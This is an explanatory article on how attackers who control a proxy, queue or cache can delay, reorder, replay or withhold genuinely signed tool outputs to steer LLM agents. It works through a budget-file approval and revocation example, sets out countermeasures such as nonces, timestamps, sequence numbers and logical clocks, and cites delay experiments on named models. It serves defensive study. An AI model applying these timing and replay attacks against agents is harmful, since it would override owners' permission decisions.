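# Signed Tool Outputs and AI Agents: Reordering, Delay and Replay

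## What a signature on a tool output proves and what it leaves open

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses the steps and ordinary software carries them out. The model reads a user's request, calls a tool such as a calendar, a database or a payment service, reads the output, and decides on the next step. Tool output is the data that a tool or sensor returns, which the model reads as evidence about the world.

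A valid digital signature on a tool's output shows who produced the output and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show whether the output arrived on time, what the tool reported before or after it, or which question it answered. An attacker who cannot forge outputs can therefore still deliver genuine ones late, out of order or more than once, or withhold them.

### The tool-call loop

Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI’s OODA Loop Problem*, an essay of October 2025, quote the AI company Anthropic's definition of agents as "models using tools in a loop". Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, make the loop exact. They write Σ* for the set of all strings of text. A tool is a function

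tool : Σ* → Σ*

that takes arguments as text and returns its output as text. The core of the agent, which is the language model, is a probabilistic function

Core : Σ* → Σ* × P(V × Σ*)

where V is the list of known tools and P stands for "any set of". The core takes the transcript h of everything so far and returns some text together with a set of tool calls, each a pair of tool name and arguments. The software runs those calls, appends the results to the transcript, and hands the longer transcript back to the core.

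Neither function takes time as an argument, so any information the model gets about an output's age must be in the transcript. The transcript lists outputs in the order the software appended them. If a and b are two outputs, the transcripts "h, a, b" and "h, b, a" are different inputs, and the core may choose different actions for them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for the messages in this loop. Its specification page *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application that coordinates the model, keeps the conversation history and enforces security policy. It creates clients, each of which talks to exactly one server, and the servers offer the tools. In the worked example in MCP's *Tools* (2026), a client sends a `tools/call` request with the id 2, the tool name `get_weather` and the location New York. The server answers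 with the same id, an error flag and text giving the current weather as 72°F and partly cloudy.

The id ties the answer to the call, but it is in the envelope around the result, not in the result's text. The text has no date. The specification allows an optional annotation for modification times, but the example doesn't include one. If a cache delivered the same text a week later, it would still read as the current weather.

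### Signatures and authentication codes

In a digital signature scheme, the signer has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. To sign a message m, the signer computes s = Sign(private key, m). A receiver then computes Verify(public key, m, s), which returns valid or invalid. If the scheme is secure, nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature on a message the signer never signed, so changing even one character of m makes the check fail.

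A message authentication code does a similar job with one secret key that the sender and receiver share. Dhekne (2026) describes *Modelstamp*, a library that checks stored machine-learning models before a program loads them, and writes the code as t = HMAC_K(M), where HMAC is a standard construction, K is the shared key, M is the message and t is the resulting tag. The receiver recomputes the tag and compares it with the one received. Since a receiver who can do this could also have made the tag, the code proves only that some holder of the key produced it. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) gives the same caveat for the HMAC tags in its own defence for agents. For tool outputs, the difference matters when a proxy on the route holds the shared key, because that proxy can forge tags, whereas it could only check public-key signatures. Below, "signature" covers both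 unless the difference matters.

Verify has three inputs: the key, the message and the signature. All three are the same tomorrow as today, and the same on the tenth delivery as on the first, so the answer is the same too. Dhekne's own tests of the library confirmed this for stored models, where a replay passed the check, as the design predicted. *Verifiable Manifest Signing* makes the separation visible in a formula. This design, in full *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026), lets tools run only through signed and logged manifests, and it bounds the chance of a successful attack by a sum:

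P(attack) ≤ P(forge) + P(replay) + P(tamper)

A stronger signature scheme makes forgery less likely, but the bound on replay depends on how large the timing uncertainty from clock drift and network delay is relative to the length of the freshness window.

Encrypted connections do not close the gap either. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies relays that users place between an agent and the company that runs its model. The relay decrypts traffic on one connection and encrypts it again on the next, so the encryption protects each connection separately and the relay has every message in plain text. The paper covers model responses, but a proxy in front of a tool is in the same position. A signature that runs from the tool to the agent stops such a relay from rewriting an output, but the relay can still control when the output is passed on.

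### Payload-only and context-bound signatures

How much a signature proves depends on what the signer signed. *HTTP Message Signatures*, a standard from the IETF, the body that standardises internet protocols, states that a valid signature is proof only "with respect to the subset of message components that was signed".

A payload-only signature covers the content of a tool output and nothing else:

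s = Sign(key, output)

It stays valid wherever and whenever someone delivers the output. A context-bound signature also covers the request, session or turn for which the tool produced the output, for example

s = Sign(key, output + fingerprint of the request + session number)

where the fingerprint is a hash, a short value that changes whenever the request does. The receiver takes the request and session from its own records. If the output belongs to another request, the receiver rebuilds a different message and the check fails.

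In an example from the IETF standard, a server replies that it is busy and signs the status, the content type and a fingerprint of the reply's body. It can also sign the request's host, method, path and body fingerprint, each marked `req`. The requester must then keep the original request to check the reply. Without the components marked `req`, the same signed "busy" reply would pass as an answer to any request to any of that server's addresses.

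A signature can tie a response to one particular request only if it covers something that sets that request apart from others. Under the standard, the marked components can cover only what the request contains. If an agent asks "may I share this file?" on Monday and sends the identical request on Tuesday, Monday's answer will also verify as the answer to Tuesday's request. Including a nonce, a value used only once, in the signed part of each request would prevent this. The request id in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a weak candidate for the nonce because the protocol only forbids reusing the id of a request that is still waiting for its response, so a client may reuse an older one. MCP also has no sessions of its own, so a signature that should hold for only one session needs a session number from the application.

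Honest relays often reformat a message without changing its meaning. Luo and colleagues found that signing the whole payload causes these messages to be rejected, so their scheme signs a standardised form of only the fields that the agent will execute. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026), a study of signed requirements that one agent hands to another, reports the same problem: re-encoding the requirements triggers a refusal even when their meaning is unchanged. A designer therefore has to choose which parts of the context to sign, and an attacker can change the rest.

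### The attacker

The attacker has no signing key and cannot edit an output without invalidating its signature, but does control a point on the route: a proxy that forwards outputs, a queue where they wait, a cache that stores them for later use, or a scheduler that decides which one goes next. The attacker can therefore delay genuine outputs (hold them back before their first delivery), reorder them (deliver them in a different order from the one in which they would have arrived), replay them (deliver them again, or in a task or state for which the tool did not produce them), or withhold them (never deliver them).

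Vashagh (2026), in *ChronosAttack*, grants the attacker only the first of these powers. Output i would naturally arrive at time tᵢ, and the attacker can shift it to

tᵢ′ = tᵢ + δᵢ, with 0 ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε

where ε is the longest delay allowed. The attacker cannot change, add, remove, duplicate or speed up anything, and hashes confirm that the content stays the same. Reordering comes free with delay. If output 1 would arrive before output 2, any δ₁ greater than t₂ − t₁ puts it behind. For outputs that arrive a tenth of a second apart, a pause that no user would notice is enough.

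*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers replay, using B(r, C) = 1 to mean that a result r belongs to the context C in which the agent uses it. C includes the task, the state of the outside world and the point the agent has reached. A result r produced in context C₁ has B(r, C₁) = 1, and misbinding occurs if the agent uses it in a context C₂ where B(r, C₂) = 0. The string r is the same in both contexts, so a check on the string alone cannot distinguish correct use from misbinding. The attacker in *TRAP* cannot switch off the checks on the agent's actions or change the outside system directly, so any wrong action has to come from the agent itself. The paper treats a faulty component as equivalent to an attacker, and a recovery routine that restores a result into the wrong task does the same damage without anyone intending it.

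Grigor and colleagues consider a more powerful party, the host, meaning whoever runs the agent's machine. Their framework lets an outsider verify that an agent's outputs are authentic even if the host is malicious. They acknowledge that the host may still delay or reorder outputs, that the guarantees cover only results that eventually arrive, and that the host could have steered the agent's decisions by timing or suppression even when the outputs are authentic.

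Reordering, delay and replay are different from prompt injection, which Simon Willison identified in 2022. In prompt injection, text from an untrusted source contains instructions, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A replayed approval contains no instruction, so a filter that searches outputs for suspicious commands won't detect it. Signatures also have different effects on the two problems. A signature exposes an instruction inserted in transit, but not one already on the web page that the tool fetched and signed.

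A tool that signs falsehoods is a separate problem from attacks by delay, reordering, replay and withholding, in which every tool is honest and every output was true when the tool signed it. Grigor and colleagues assume that each outside component behaves as its specification describes, and leave faulty ones out of scope. In Dhekne's library, a model that was malicious when its owner first stored it passes every later check. *Signed but Not Safe* identifies a weak point just before the signature, in the step that extracts the requirements to be signed. An error there produces a valid signature on the wrong requirement. *Instruction Self-Arbitration* distinguishes authenticated origin from delegated authority, because a true statement from a genuine sender may still come from someone with no right to decide the matter.

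### A signed approval and a signed revocation

Suppose a company's agent must send a budget file to an outside auditor at 9:30 if the file's owner approves. The agent asks a permissions tool whether the owner approves and, in a separate request, asks it to report any change. At 9:00 the tool answers the first request with a signed approval. At 9:20 the owner withdraws approval, and the tool answers the second request with a signed revocation. Neither message contains a time. If nobody interferes, the agent reads the approval, then the revocation, and does not send the file.

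*Reordering.* The attacker holds the approval in a queue until 9:21, one minute after the revocation arrives, so the transcript ends with the approval. The owner appears to have refused at first and then agreed, and the agent shares the file at 9:30.

With delay, the approval arrives on time, but the revocation does not arrive until 9:40. At 9:30 the agent has only the approval, so it acts on it. The revocation is valid when it arrives, but the file has already gone.

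In a replay attack, both outputs arrive on time. At 9:29 the agent asks again whether the owner approves, and a cache the attacker controls returns the approval from 9:00. The agent takes it for a new answer and shares the file. Zhi and colleagues built a similar test case, in which a genuine sharing approval reaches the agent after someone has revoked the authorisation behind it.

In a withholding attack, the revocation never arrives. Until 9:30, the agent cannot tell this apart from a delay or from a morning when the owner did not change their mind, because a missing message has no signature to check. The attack works here because the agent, once it has the approval, shares the file unless a revocation arrives. If the attacker had suppressed the approval instead, the agent would have kept the file, so withholding can only push an agent towards what it does when it receives no further message.

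A gateway in front of this agent would be ordinary software between the model and its tools that can withhold an output or refuse an action. With payload-only signatures, the gateway finds every output valid in all four cases. Context-bound signatures let it catch the replay. The approval from 9:00 is signed for the first request, so the gateway rejects it as an answer to the third, as long as the two requests differ in some signed field. These signatures do not expose the other attacks, because each output there answers the request for which the tool produced it. In the reordering case, the gateway can see that the approval answers the earlier request, but this is only a clue, since a tool may answer its first request last even when there is no attack. To recover the order of events, the gateway needs timestamps or sequence numbers from the tool.

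Schneier and Raghavan use the term "semantic integrity" for verifying "not just content but context", which signatures do not do, and they ask how anyone could sign semantics. Here, more narrowly, an agent has semantic integrity when it draws the conclusion that the true time, order and purpose of the tool outputs support. Under reordering and replay, that conclusion at 9:30 is that the owner has revoked the approval. Under delay and withholding, the agent has only the approval, whose true time is 9:00. This supports "the owner approved at 9:00" but not the stronger claim "the owner approves now". An agent that shares the file on that basis loses semantic integrity, even though it could not have known of the revocation, while an agent that waits for a fresh answer keeps it. An agent with semantic integrity can still be wrong. If the permissions tool itself wrongly reported at 9:29 that the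 approval still stood, an agent that believed it would reach a false conclusion but keep its semantic integrity, because the output supported that conclusion.

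## How nonces, timestamps and sequence numbers work, and where each stops

A designer can make a signed tool output prove more than its origin and content by including a nonce, a timestamp from the tool's clock, or a sequence number (a counter that the tool increases with each message) in the signed part. Each rules out some attacks and leaves others open. Protocol security researchers defined the relevant guarantees decades before language models called tools, and their definitions fit agents with little change.

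### Levels of authentication

In *A Hierarchy of Authentication Specifications* (1997), the computer scientist Gavin Lowe ranked the possible meanings of "A has authenticated B" from weak to strong. Tamarin's *Property Specification*, a chapter in the manual of a program that proves properties of protocols or finds attacks on them, gives the levels in plain language. For an agent A that accepts an output apparently from a tool B, they are:

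- *Aliveness*: B has run the protocol at some time, with anyone and about anything.
- *Weak agreement*: B has run the protocol with A as the other party.
- *Non-injective agreement*: A and B also agree on the content of the message.
- *Injective agreement*: each acceptance by A also has its own run by B, so one run can't serve for two acceptances.

The exact versions are formulas about a record of events. Commit(A, B, m)@i means that at moment i, A finishes a run apparently with B and accepts the data m. Running(B, A, m)@j means that at moment j, B carries out its part with A as the other party and m as the data. Non-injective agreement then requires that

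for every Commit(A, B, m)@i there is a Running(B, A, m)@j

and injective agreement adds that no other Commit, by anyone, contains the same m. Taken literally, the added condition fails for an honest tool that sends the text "approved" on Monday and again on Tuesday. This is why the Tamarin manual requires m to include a fresh value in every run.

A payload-only signature fits none of the four levels well, because the tool may lack information about who will read its output. In 2023, Wilson, Asplund and Johansson added levels for this case in *Extending the Authentication Hierarchy with One-Way Agreement*. One of these, one-way non-injective agreement, requires only that for every Commit(A, B, m) there is a Running(B, A′, m), where A′ can be any party.

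The definitions imply that a payload-only signature reaches this one-way level and no higher. Only B has the key, so B must have produced exactly m. But B may have produced it for another agent, which rules out weak agreement unless the payload names the recipient. Agents can also accept the same signed payload any number of times, which rules out injectivity. Wilson and colleagues illustrate this second failure with a trace in which A completes two runs and B only one, because the attacker replays B's first reply as the second.

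Readers of a security proof need to know which level of agreement it covers. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier formal analysis of a draft of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic. That analysis proved a property that matches one-way non-injective agreement, so the proof doesn't rule out replay. They add that this isn't evidence that replay attacks on TLS exist.

Injective agreement stops replay but not preplay, in which the attacker collects the answer before the agent asks the question. Suppose an agent numbers its requests 1, 2, 3 and the tool signs the number into each reply. At 8:00 the attacker sends the tool a request numbered 7, "may I share the budget file?", and stores the signed approval. The owner withdraws approval at 9:20. At 9:30 the agent sends its own request number 7, and the attacker blocks it and returns the stored approval. The number matches and the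 agent has never accepted this reply, so injective agreement holds. The request id 2 in MCP's weather example is just as easy to guess.

Wilson and colleagues therefore define a stronger property, recent injective agreement, which adds a Start event for the moment the agent opens the run:

Start < Running < Commit

Lowe suggested that unique and unpredictable nonces are enough to get from injective agreement to recent injective agreement, and a later paper proved it. If the agent picks the nonce at Start, no earlier event can contain it. B's run contains the nonce, so B's run came after Start.

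Even this property sets no limit on the time between Start and Commit, so a reply that arrives a day late satisfies it as long as the agent is still waiting. The hierarchy also has no level for the order of two different runs. The strongest guarantee above therefore allows both delay and reordering, and a designer has to deal with them separately.

### Timestamps and a cache of seen nonces

The commonest check combines a timestamp with a nonce chosen by the sender. The tool signs its output m together with its clock reading T and a random value N. The receiver has its own clock reading R, a window W for the greatest acceptable age, and an allowance ε for the difference between the two clocks. It then proceeds as follows:

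1. Verify the signature over m, T and N, and reject the message if it fails.
2. Reject if R − T is greater than W (too old) or T − R is greater than ε (from the future).
3. Reject if N is already in the cache.
4. Put N in the cache and accept the message.
5. Delete N once the receiver's clock has passed T + W, because step 2 rejects any later copy.

The signature check has to come first. Otherwise an attacker could fill the cache with made-up nonces.

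This check bounds an output's age. If the clocks differ by at most ε, then R − T differs from the true age by at most ε as well, and every accepted output satisfies

age ≤ W + ε

With a window of 30 seconds and clocks that agree to within 2 seconds, no accepted output is more than 32 seconds old. This bound depends on the clocks staying in agreement, so an attacker who can set the receiver's clock back by an hour can deliver hour-old outputs.

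Timestamps reduce the number of messages a protocol needs, because the receiver doesn't have to send anything first. *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, Abadi and Needham's 1994 set of design principles, gives this as one reason why Kerberos, a widely used login protocol, relies on timestamps. It also makes timestamps suitable for alerts that a tool sends to an agent unprompted, such as a revocation.

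The cache is the weak part. A receiver that keeps it in memory loses it in a crash, and then accepts every old message whose timestamp is still inside the window. The receiver can prevent this by rejecting any message stamped earlier than the restart time plus ε. A cache can also be too small. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) proposes AttestMCP, an extension of MCP that adds a server identity, a timestamp, a random 32-byte nonce and an HMAC tag to each message. Clients keep a "sliding window of 1,000 nonces per server with 30-second validity" and reject messages with duplicate nonces or expired timestamps.

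The two numbers conflict on a busy connection. The paper doesn't specify what a client does when the window is full. If it drops the oldest nonce, a simple calculation gives the limit:

1,000 nonces ÷ 30 seconds ≈ 33 messages per second

Above that rate, a nonce can leave the cache while its message is still valid. At 50 messages a second, the cache covers only the last 20 seconds, so a replay 25 seconds after the first delivery passes both checks. An attacker who can also delay messages can hold back the outputs from the 30 seconds before the target output, deliver the target first, and then release the others. Up to 60 seconds' worth of valid messages can then pass through the cache in 30 seconds, which halves the threshold to about 17 messages a second.

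These figures are calculated from the published parameters, and nobody has reported such an attack. A client could avoid the problem by sizing the cache to the traffic, or by refusing new messages while the window is full, though it would then stall. Maloyan and Namiot measured a median of 0.1 milliseconds for looking up and inserting a nonce, so speed is no obstacle to a larger cache. They had not formally verified AttestMCP or tested attempts to bypass it. Their main result, a fall in attack success from 52.8% to 12.4%, comes from injection and cross-server attacks, so it is little evidence of how well the replay rule works.

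A longer window accepts older requests, but a replay bound can make it look safer. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* calculates its bound for signed tool requests by dividing the timing uncertainty by the length of the window. With an uncertainty of 0.3 seconds, the bound is 1% for a 30-second window and 0.1% for a 300-second window, even though the latter admits requests that are five minutes old. The formula covers requests that are accepted after they expire, but not genuine requests that an attacker delivers before they expire.

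A valid timestamp also doesn't show whom the message was for. Abadi and Needham describe a key-exchange protocol by Denning and Sacco in which A sends B a signed and timestamped key, but the signed part doesn't name B. B can pass the signed part on to C and pose as A for as long as the timestamp is valid. Two agents that share a permissions tool have the same problem. If the tool signs "approved" without naming the agent, an attacker can copy the first agent's approval to the second. The second agent's nonce check won't catch the copy, because that agent has its own cache and the nonce isn't in it.

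### A nonce sent in the request and signed into the reply

In this scheme the receiver chooses the nonce:

1. The agent picks an unpredictable value N, records the time t₀ on its own clock, and sends N with its request.
2. The tool signs its output together with N and a fingerprint of the request.
3. At time t₁ the agent receives the reply. It verifies the signature and compares N and the fingerprint with its own record.
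4. The agent rejects the reply if t₁ − t₀ exceeds a limit L. Otherwise it accepts the reply and deletes N, so that a second copy finds no open request.

Since N didn't exist before t₀, the tool must have signed the reply after t₀. At the moment of arrival, then,

age < t₁ − t₀ ≤ L

Both times come from the agent's clock, so the tool doesn't need one. The bound may be much higher than the reply's actual age. If a request takes 9 seconds to reach the tool and the reply takes 1 second to return, the agent can conclude only that the reply is less than 10 seconds old.

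A nonce limits how old a signature can be, but the signed data may be older. A permissions tool that refreshes its records every ten minutes can sign a new nonce with an answer that went out of date nine minutes earlier. To limit the age of the data, the tool has to refresh its records after the request arrives or sign the time when it last refreshed them.

The fingerprint in step 2 is necessary because a nonce alone doesn't identify the question. Abadi and Needham give an example from a protocol by Woo and Lam, in which B checks whether A is present by sending A a nonce. A encrypts the nonce with a key that only A and a server share, and B asks the server to check the result. An attacker C opens two connections to B at once, one in A's name and one in its own. C encrypts the nonce meant for A with C's own key and returns it on C's own connection. The server's answer to B contains the nonce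 meant for A but no name, so B concludes that A is present. Abadi and Needham say the protocol broke a general rule that the interpretation of a message should depend only on its content.

An agent that sends two requests at once is open to a similar trick. Suppose it sends unsigned requests about a public brochure, with nonce N₁, and the budget file, with nonce N₂. A proxy swaps the nonces before the requests reach the tool. The tool answers the brochure request with a signed "approved, N₂", and the agent reads this as approval for the budget file. If the signature also covers a fingerprint of the request, the agent finds that the fingerprint and the nonce belong to different requests and rejects the reply.

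A request nonce can't protect a message that nobody requested, and each request requires a round trip. The nonce also gives no protection if the receiver skips the comparison in step 3, as at least one verifier has done.

### Sequence numbers and the sliding window

IPsec, a set of protocols that protects individual packets of internet traffic, numbers every packet that a sender protects under one key. Honest networks often deliver packets out of order, so a receiver that insisted on exact order would throw away good traffic. RFC 4303 (2005), the IETF document that specifies IPsec's main packet format, uses a sliding window instead. The receiver stores the highest valid number so far, h, and one mark for each of the last w numbers. When a packet with number n arrives, the receiver does the following:

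1. If n is less than h − w + 1, reject the packet as too old to judge.
2. If n is inside the window and already has a mark, reject it as a repeat.
3. Verify the packet's authentication code, and reject the packet if the code is wrong.
4. If n is greater than h, move the window up so that n becomes the new h.
5. Mark n as seen and accept the packet.

The receiver moves the window only after step 3 succeeds. If it moved the window earlier, an attacker could send one forged packet with a very high sequence number and push all the genuine packets out of the window.

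Suppose that h is 1000 and w is 64, the default size that RFC 4303 recommends. The window then runs from 937 to 1000. If packet 990 has not arrived before, four further arrivals give these results:

| Arrival | Window on arrival | Decision | Window afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1003 | 937–1000 | Above the window: accept and move it up | 940–1003 |
| 990 | 940–1003 | Inside, no mark: accept and mark | 940–1003 |
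| 990 again | 940–1003 | Inside, already marked: reject | 940–1003 |
| 930 | 940–1003 | Below the window: reject | 940–1003 |

The receiver rejects 930 even if it is a genuine packet arriving for the first time, because it no longer has a record for that number. RFC 6479 (2012) describes a faster way to store the marks, using a ring of fixed blocks with one block to spare. As the window advances, the receiver clears whole blocks instead of shifting every mark. The rule for accepting packets stays the same.

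The window prevents any packet from being accepted twice, but it can accept packet 990 after packet 1003. That suits a network layer, because other software puts the data back in order later. An agent that appends outputs to its transcript as they arrive has no such software unless someone adds it. A stricter receiver accepts only numbers higher than the last one it accepted, so it loses any output that arrives late. Alternatively, the receiver can accept only the next number and hold later outputs until the gap fills. The model then reads every output in the order the tool sent them, but an attacker who withholds one output can block all the later ones.

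Neither rule limits how old an output can be. If the last accepted number is 40, output 41 is acceptable whether it arrives a second or a month later. Sequence numbers also can't reveal a missing last message, since a gap becomes visible only when a higher number arrives. In the budget-file example, suppose the approval is number 41 and the revocation is number 42. An attacker who delivers 42 first exposes the reordering, but delivering 41 and withholding 42 leaves no gap.

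A hash chain makes the numbering harder to confuse. The tool computes a running fingerprint

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, mₖ)

from the previous fingerprint and the new output, and signs hₖ along with output k. A receiver that has the earlier outputs can recompute the chain and confirm that it has all of them, unaltered and in order. This adds protection when a tool restarts from an old backup and issues a second, different output with the number 41. The plain numbers look the same, but the two fingerprints differ. Two agents that compare fingerprints can also discover that they have received different histories. A chain has no way to expose the absence of its newest entry, so withholding the revocation still works.

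### Epoch identifiers

RFC 9334 (2023) describes an architecture for remote attestation, in which a device proves to a verifier that its software is in the expected state. Wilson and colleagues use attestation to show why recentness matters, since an attacker can store an accurate report from a device, compromise the device, and then submit the stored report. Besides timestamps and nonces, the RFC describes epoch identifiers. A distributor periodically sends a new identifier to all parties, each sender includes the latest one in what it signs, and the receiver checks that it is current. Only the distributor needs a clock, and one identifier serves many senders and receivers.

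A new identifier reaches some parties before others, so a receiver usually has to accept one or more earlier identifiers as well. Let the distributor issue an unpredictable identifier every D seconds, let the receiver accept the latest k of them, and let d be the longest time an identifier takes to reach the receiver. The oldest acceptable identifier is then at most kD + d seconds old when the next one arrives and displaces it. Since no tool could have signed an identifier before it existed,

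age < kD + d

If a new identifier is issued every 10 seconds, two are acceptable at a time, and delivery takes up to 1 second, an accepted output is less than 21 seconds old.

This bound fails if the attacker controls the route from the distributor, because they can hold back new identifiers and keep an old epoch current indefinitely. The receiver can limit this with a timer, by refusing outputs once the next identifier is overdue. It also needs a separate cache to detect replays, because every message in an epoch carries the same identifier. These identifiers mark periods of time and don't track the state of a file or permission. A state epoch, by contrast, is a counter attached to one object that rises when that object's permissions change.

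### A genuine approval that passes three checks

The budget-file example shows that an age bound still leaves some attacks possible. The permissions tool signs each output with a timestamp and a random nonce, and the agent checks each output against a 30-second window and a nonce cache. For simplicity, the clocks agree exactly.

- At 12:00:00 the tool signs an approval.
- At 12:00:05 the owner revokes it.
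- At 12:00:25 the attacker delivers the approval to the agent for the first time.

The signature is valid because nobody has changed the approval. The timestamp passes because the approval is 25 seconds old and the limit is 30. The nonce passes because the agent has not received it before. All three checks work as designed, yet the agent shares the file 20 seconds after the owner withdrew permission.

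If the window is W seconds and the revocation comes r seconds after signing, the attacker can succeed by delivering the output at any time between r and W seconds after signing. Here that span is 25 seconds. A 5-second window would eliminate it, but a revocation 2 seconds after signing would still leave a span of 3 seconds. Short windows also reject legitimate outputs on slow connections. A 30-second window does almost nothing against reordering, because it is hundreds of times longer than the delays of 66 to 136 milliseconds that changed models' decisions in Vashagh's experiments.

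A request nonce would help only if the agent also enforced a strict time limit. If the agent sent its question at 11:59:59, the reply took 26 seconds, so the agent would reject it under a 10-second limit but accept it under a 30-second one. Sequence numbers would help if the revocation had arrived first, because a strict receiver would refuse number 41 after number 42. IPsec's window would still accept number 41.

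It is safer for the agent to ask again, with a new nonce, just before it shares the file. A reply to a question sent at 12:00:25 must be later than the revocation, so an honest tool that reads its current records will report that the owner has revoked permission. The owner could still revoke permission during the check-to-use gap, the time between the tool's reading of its records and the agent's action. To prevent this, the system that holds the file has to check the permission as part of the action, for example by comparing the file's current state epoch with the one in the approval. Researchers have begun to test that approach on agents.

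### Order across tools

The strict sequence rules recover the order of outputs from one tool. Most agents use several tools, and each numbers its outputs separately. If a permissions tool sends output 57 and a staff directory sends output 1203, the numbers don't show which came first or how much time passed between them.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, explained what it takes to compare them. He defined "a happened before b", written a → b, by three rules:

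1. If a and b occur in the same process and a comes first, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

If neither a → b nor b → a holds, the events are concurrent, meaning neither could have influenced the other. If two tools never exchange messages, directly or through others, every event in one is concurrent with every event in the other, so numbering the events within each tool cannot order them across the two.

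An agent can't rely on arrival order to tell which tool output was sent first, even without an attacker. Lamport gives the example of a central scheduler that grants requests in the order they arrive. Process 1 sends the scheduler a request and then sends a message to process 2, which receives it and sends the scheduler its own request. Process 2's request can reach the scheduler first, even though process 1 sent its request earlier. An agent that reads tool outputs as they arrive can get the order wrong in the same way.

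Lamport's logical clocks number events in an order consistent with such chains of messages. Each process keeps a counter and raises it between any two events. Each message carries the sender's counter, and the receiver sets its counter to a value greater than the one in the message and no lower than its current one. If a → b, the counter at a is lower than the counter at b.

Suppose the permissions tool signs the auditor's approval when its counter is 3. The staff directory records that the auditor's contract has ended when its own counter is 8, and notifies the permissions tool, which moves its counter to 9 and signs a revocation at 10. An agent that receives all three outputs in any order can correctly put the end of the contract (8) before the revocation (10). It can also put the approval (3) before the end of the contract (8), but this order is meaningless because the two events are concurrent,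 and the contract may have ended first in real time. A lower number doesn't prove that one event caused another, even though a cause always has a lower number than its effect.

Lamport's algorithm assumes that processes follow the rules, so the tools must sign their counters to guard against an attacker on the route. Hash chains can give stronger evidence of order, because a counter value such as 8 is easy to guess, but nobody can know a fingerprint in advance. If the permissions tool includes the directory's latest fingerprint in the revocation it signs, the revocation must therefore be later than the directory's entry.

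Both methods require the tools to cooperate, but tools from different companies often have no connection to each other. An agent can establish the order of the replies itself by calling the tools one after the other. If it sends the directory a new nonce only after the permissions tool's reply has arrived, the directory's signed reply must be later than the permissions tool's. The agent can then no longer make the two calls in parallel.

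Physical clocks are the remaining option, and Lamport recommends them when events influence each other outside the system, as when the owner phones a colleague after changing a setting. If each tool's clock is within ε of true time, two timestamps prove an order only when they differ by more than 2ε. With clocks accurate to 50 milliseconds, an approval stamped 12:00:05.00 by one tool and a revocation stamped 12:00:05.04 by another could have occurred in either order.

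### Delay and a slow network

An agent cannot tell why a message is late by checking the message. Suppose a tool signs an approval at 12:00:00 and the agent receives it 25 seconds later. A congested network may have taken all 25 seconds to deliver it, or the network may have taken 1 second and an attacker held the message for the other 24. In both cases the agent receives the same characters, with the same valid signature, at the same reading of its own clock, so any procedure that uses only these inputs must give the same result. A stronger signature wouldn't help, and a more accurate clock would only measure the delay more precisely.

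Other evidence, such as a trusted log from a router on the way, could separate the two cases, but the agent would then rely on a source that the attacker doesn't control. Lamport made the related point that the concept of failure has meaning only in terms of physical time. An agent needs a clock to tell that a message is late. The clock lets it set a deadline, but a message can miss that deadline because of either an attacker or a bad connection.

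A deadline needs a rule for what the agent does when it passes. If an approval doesn't arrive in time, the agent can leave the file unshared. A missing revocation is harder to handle, because normally there is none to receive. The tool can send a signed, timestamped confirmation every few seconds that nothing has changed, along with the number of its latest output, and the agent can stop acting when the confirmations stop. If confirmations come every 5 seconds and the agent refuses to act on one more than 6 seconds old, an attacker can conceal a revocation for at most 6 seconds plus the clock error. An attacker who keeps blocking confirmations can still stop the agent from working, as can a network fault.

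## Experiments that delay or reorder genuine tool outputs

In the ChronosAttack experiments of September 2026, Vashagh tested whether delays of about a tenth of a second, too short for a freshness window to catch, can change an agent's decision. Every output arrives exactly once, so the experiments do not involve replay.

### How ChronosAttack works

The agent chooses a cloud-backup provider in one scenario and a shipping partner in the other. Each scenario has three options, A, B and C, and three tools that each return one output. The attacker wants the agent to choose A. A scheduler assigns each output a natural arrival time and calculates the smallest delays that produce the order the attacker wants.

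| Scenario | Natural order | Attacked order | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud backup | reliability, risk, cost | risk, cost, reliability | 136 ms on reliability |
| Shipping | delivery, claims, price | claims, delivery, price | 66 ms on delivery |

The experiment didn't use signatures. Signatures covering only the payload would have verified in either order because the content was identical. Separate sequence numbers from each tool wouldn't have revealed the change in order either.

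The agent reads the outputs one at a time and makes a provisional choice after each. These choices stay in the transcript, and the agent may revise them later. Its instructions are to use all the evidence together and not to treat an output's position as a sign of importance, quality or trust. An ideal agent would therefore end with the same choice under both orders. In the budget-file example, by contrast, the order of the approval and the revocation matters.

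### Choices under the natural and attacked orders

Vashagh ran four models 30 times under each order in each scenario. The figures give the share of runs in which the model finally chose A:

| Model | Cloud, natural | Cloud, attacked | Shipping, natural | Shipping, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.0% | 83.3% | 10.0% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 100% | 6.7% | 100% | 80.0% |
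| DeepSeek V4 Flash (DeepSeek) | 6.7% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 46.7% | 93.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The attack worked on GPT-5.6 Sol in both scenarios and on Claude in the cloud scenario. It had the opposite effect on Gemini, which chose the attacker's target, A, in all 30 cloud runs under the natural order but in only 2 of 30 under the attacked order. DeepSeek chose A in two more runs out of 30 under the attacked order in each scenario, a difference that could easily be chance.

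The largest shift towards the target, GPT-5.6 Sol's in the cloud scenario, went from 0 of 30 runs to 25 of 30. A 95% score interval, a standard method for small samples, shows how precise the second figure is. With p = 25/30, n = 30 and z = 1.96, its limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

which gives 66% to 93%. The same formula gives 0% to 11% for 0 of 30. The two intervals are far apart, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the shift, although its exact size is uncertain. These intervals cover only the variation between repeated runs of the same task, and the study has just two tasks.

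### Text order and accumulated history

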